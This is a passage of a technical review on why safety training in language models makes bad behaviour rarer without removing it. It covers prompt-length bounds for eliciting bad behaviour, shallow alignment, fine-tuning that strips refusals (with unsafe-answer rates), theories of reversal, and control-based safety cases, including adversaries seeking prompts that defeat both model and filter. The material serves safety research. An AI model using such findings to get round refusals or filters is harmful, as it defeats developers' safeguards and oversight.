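The proof resembles Bayesian updating, with the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies that component's odds by about $e^D$, so even a tiny initial weight grows exponentially. With $D = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt length is 17.5 sentences for an initial weight of one in a million and 31.3 for one in a trillion, so making the behaviour a million times rarer adds only about 14 sentences.

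Some common safeguards lengthen the prompt an adversary needs but don't make such a prompt impossible. Sampling $n$ responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n/D$ sentences. If the developer puts fixed instructions before the user's text, the extra length grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so an adversary has to supply more text.

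Wolf and colleagues estimated the constants for Llama models and two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They found $\log(1/w)$ between 18 and 30 and $D$ between 5 and 20, for which the formula gives one to seven sentences at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their estimate of $D$ was about five times larger for a chat model than for its pre-trained version. They conjecture that alignment training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which could help an adversary. For example, if $w$ fell from 1% to one in 100 million while $D$ rose from 1 to 5, the length given by the formula would fall from 8.3 to 4.4 sentences.

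The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of bad behaviour. The model's distribution must be a mixture with a component that keeps behaving badly. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not always one with such a component. For example, if a model gives the bad answer $a$ 1% of the time regardless of the earlier text, no prompt can change that rate, so the model has no such component and the theorem does not apply.

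Many readers also object that the existence of a bad prompt is little evidence about ordinary use, which depends on the average failure rate over the prompts people actually send. This rate can be tiny even if a disastrous prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues strengthen the theorem by showing that most sufficiently long texts drawn from $P_-$ have the same effect, but ordinary users do not write such texts. The objection is weaker when users deliberately look for bad prompts, as they have with jailbreaks. Even then, the theorem covers only the model's next sentence and does not account for filters outside the model.

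### Small changes over retained abilities

Early studies of models' internals also suggested that fine-tuning makes a behaviour rarer rather than removing it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation, which they call a wrapper. A few gradient steps on a related task revived the hidden capability. Lee and co-authors (2024) found something similar in GPT-2 after using DPO to reduce toxic text. The vectors that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Both studies used small models or artificial tasks.

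Also in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors compared aligned chat models with their base models token by token. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request and then fell close to zero. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal. If a response began differently, the model continued much as the base model would.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a proof of why this happens. Let each complete response have a harm score between 0 and 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected score once the first $t$ tokens are known. The gradient of the expected harm is then

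$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where the covariance is over the choice of token $t$. A position contributes only if different tokens there lead to different expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens settle the score, every later position contributes exactly zero, however long training lasts.

Suppose a model opens with a refusal half the time and otherwise begins to comply. After a compliant opening, it refuses 10% of the time. The response has a harm score of 1 if the model complies fully and 0 otherwise. If separate logits control the two choices, the gradient of the expected harm has a size of 0.225 for the opening and 0.045 for the later choice. Once training has reduced compliant openings to one in 1,000, the gradient for the later choice is only 0.00009. Further training then does little to teach the model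 to refuse after a compliant opening, because the model rarely produces one.

In this calculation the gradient becomes small but never zero. It would be exactly zero only if the harm score ignored everything after the first $k$ tokens, so that a response that starts badly and then refuses scored no better than full compliance. If the score gives credit for recovery, later positions still affect it. The theorem therefore does not quite support Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". The paper reports no experiments measuring how small the gradients are in practice.

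Other papers explain shallow change differently. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, report that the signal separating preferred from rejected responses is often in the early tokens of the training data. Training on truncated responses often worked as well as training on full ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes shallow change to the sequential loss, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence all later predictions. But pre-training uses the same kind of loss, and models still learn to write coherent text thousands of tokens long, so something more specific to safety data or objectives must be involved.

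Young proposes training the model to recover from harmful beginnings by rewarding tokens that start a refusal. After the point where harm is already determined, the best policy under this objective adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery. Adding 5 raises a recovery probability of 1% to 60%. However, the model must differ from the base model at many more positions, and a refusal halfway through an answer is not always the best response.

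Two methods show that training can change a model's predictions beyond the first tokens of a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but remained low on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. The change from training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

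Divergence at late positions is weak evidence of robust safety on its own. All positions share the same weights, so training the opening also changes later predictions, and Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm beyond the point where harm is settled. A better test is whether the model recovers after a bad opening. *ShallowDefend* comes closer to this test by overwriting the model's decision. Training had made the reply after the decision safer, but overwriting the decision could still make the reply either safer or less safe. The reply's safety therefore still depends heavily on the decision, although the paper describes the design as removing the single point of attack.

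### How quickly ordinary fine-tuning undoes refusals

Further training is a more direct test of removal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful requests. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

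| Starting model | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Same, plus 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Same, plus 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Same, plus 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
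| Same, plus 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Models that scored zero before fine-tuning could still become unsafe afterwards. For both models, the version with 256 extra safety examples was less safe after full fine-tuning than the version with none. LoRA reduced safety far less with 100 examples, but preserved less of it with 5,000.

Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 74.3% to 69.7% and Llama's from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. Llama's collapse in safety was part of a broader decline, so Qwen is clearer evidence that refusals are unusually fragile.

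Refusals also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, which changes no weights, cut Llama's unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. These results suggest that the model could still recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers into word predictions, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it.

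They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognition to refusal in the last layers. As evidence, they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result was almost guaranteed, because the next-token probabilities depend on the rest of the network only through those activations. Their curvature measurements are more informative. In the last layer, the curvature of the model's log-probabilities rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

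### Theories of reversal

Fine-tuning on examples whose gradients conflict least with refusal does not preserve safety. When Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples with the least conflict, 53% to 71% of answers were still unsafe, depending on the starting model and the selection method. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains how this could happen. Even if the initial updates are perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, curvature in the fine-tuning loss can bend the path towards them. Movement along those directions then grows with the square of training time. Near a minimum of the safety loss, that loss grows with the square of the movement, and so with the fourth power of time. Doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The result requires three geometric conditions to hold at once and does not apply to long runs. Guo and colleagues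 found Llama no less safe after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples than on 100 (71.2% unsafe answers against 75.4%).

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji and co-authors (2025), uses the sizes of the training datasets to explain why fine-tuning can be reversed. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts its training data well can encode it in few bits. They prove that if a model compresses a huge pre-training corpus and a small alignment dataset, and must then also compress a little new data, its compression of the alignment dataset deteriorates faster than that of the corpus, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. With 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 10 million of alignment data, this ratio is a million. In their experiments, models with more alignment training also lost their alignment faster when trained on opposing data, and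 the effect was stronger in larger models and after more pre-training.

The theorem assumes an ideal compressor that takes all the data into account at once. Fine-tuning computes gradients only on the new examples, so the theorem does not show how gradient descent would produce the effect. It also does not explain why ten examples can restore refusals.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the gradient steps instead. They divide responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones and calculate how one SFT step changes the total probability $S$ of the acceptable ones. For a single prompt with separate logits, their result is equivalent to

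$$\Delta\log\frac{S}{1-S} \approx \eta\Big[\langle q_+ - q_-,\, p\rangle \;-\; S\,\|q_+\|^2 + (1-S)\,\|q_-\|^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of answers in the new data, and $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the model's distributions within the acceptable and unacceptable answers. The inner product is the driving force, which depends on the new data. The remaining terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the current policy and pulls it back from whichever side it is on.

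The rebound is stronger when the policy concentrates on few answers. Suppose the unacceptable answer $a$ has a probability of 5%, and later training uses data in which all three answers are equally common, so the driving force is zero. If the policy puts the other 95% on $c$, the log-odds of an acceptable answer fall at a rate of 0.90 per unit of learning rate. If it splits the 95% equally between $b$ and $c$, the rate is 0.43. Safety training on varied responses should therefore last longer.

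Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, starting from base models without safety training. They trained the models first on safe responses with four levels of variety, then on either unsafe responses or ordinary instructions. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied responses lost their safety faster. The reversal also works in the other direction, as models with emergent misalignment returned to normal behaviour after a few steps of training on benign data.

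Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until their scores were close to the original ones, and then trained them towards the behaviour again. The longer the initial training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews. Two models can therefore behave alike on a test and still differ in how easily a behaviour returns, so a test of behaviour alone cannot show that fine-tuning has removed it.

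The theory assumes SFT on limited data and a kernel whose relative structure stays roughly stable. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in a language model, and they present the experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct test. Under the simplified formula, longer safety training should delay the reversal, because a policy with $S = 0.9999$ has much further to fall in log-odds than one with $S = 0.95$. This fits poorly with the experiments, in which safety fell back rapidly however long the initial training had lasted.

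### Trading safety against capability

In *Fundamental safety-capability trade-offs in fine-tuning large language models*, Pin-Yu Chen and co-authors (2026) analyse two methods meant to preserve safety while a model is fine-tuned for a new task. One keeps the loss on safety examples low, and the other keeps the weights close to those of the aligned model. Their bounds depend on how similar the safety examples are to the original alignment data, how much the safety prompts overlap with those for the new task, and how sharply the alignment loss rises around the aligned model. They report that numerical experiments agree with the theory.

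The trade-off between the safety and task losses comes from conflicting data or restricted models, not from fine-tuning as such. If the two datasets share no prompts and the model can represent any combination of behaviours, both losses can reach their minimum. But if every safety example for a certain prompt is a refusal and every task example for it is an answer, no policy can fit both. With nine task examples for every safety example, SFT produces a model that answers that prompt 90% of the time. Constraining the weights can also create a trade-off. If the alignment loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance from the aligned model, staying within a distance $\rho$ limits the increase to $L\rho$, but the best solution for the new task may lie farther away.

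### What developers can justify by testing

Developers cannot examine every prompt or every possible later fine-tuning run, so they rely largely on tests. If a model gives no unsafe answer to 300 requests drawn independently from some distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is below 1% with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ tests without a failure put the rate below about $3/n$ at that confidence level, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million such tests. The limit applies only to prompts from the same distribution and to the tested weights, so it does not cover a user who searches for failures or a customer who fine-tunes the model.

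A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Clymer and co-authors distinguished several kinds of argument that such a case can contain, including arguments from inability (the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried), control (safeguards around the model would prevent the harm) and trustworthiness (the model would behave well even though it could cause harm). Evidence that fine-tuning has changed a behaviour usually supports only an argument from trustworthiness, because the underlying ability often survives.

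A control argument, which relies on safeguards around the model, does not require fine-tuning to remove a behaviour completely. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 5% of those answers, then 0.05% of harmful requests produce an unsafe answer that reaches the user, provided that the two failures are independent. An adversary may look for prompts that defeat both the model and the filter, which would make the rate higher. Developers therefore have to test the model and its safeguards together, and repeat the tests on fine-tuned versions if outsiders can fine-tune the model.
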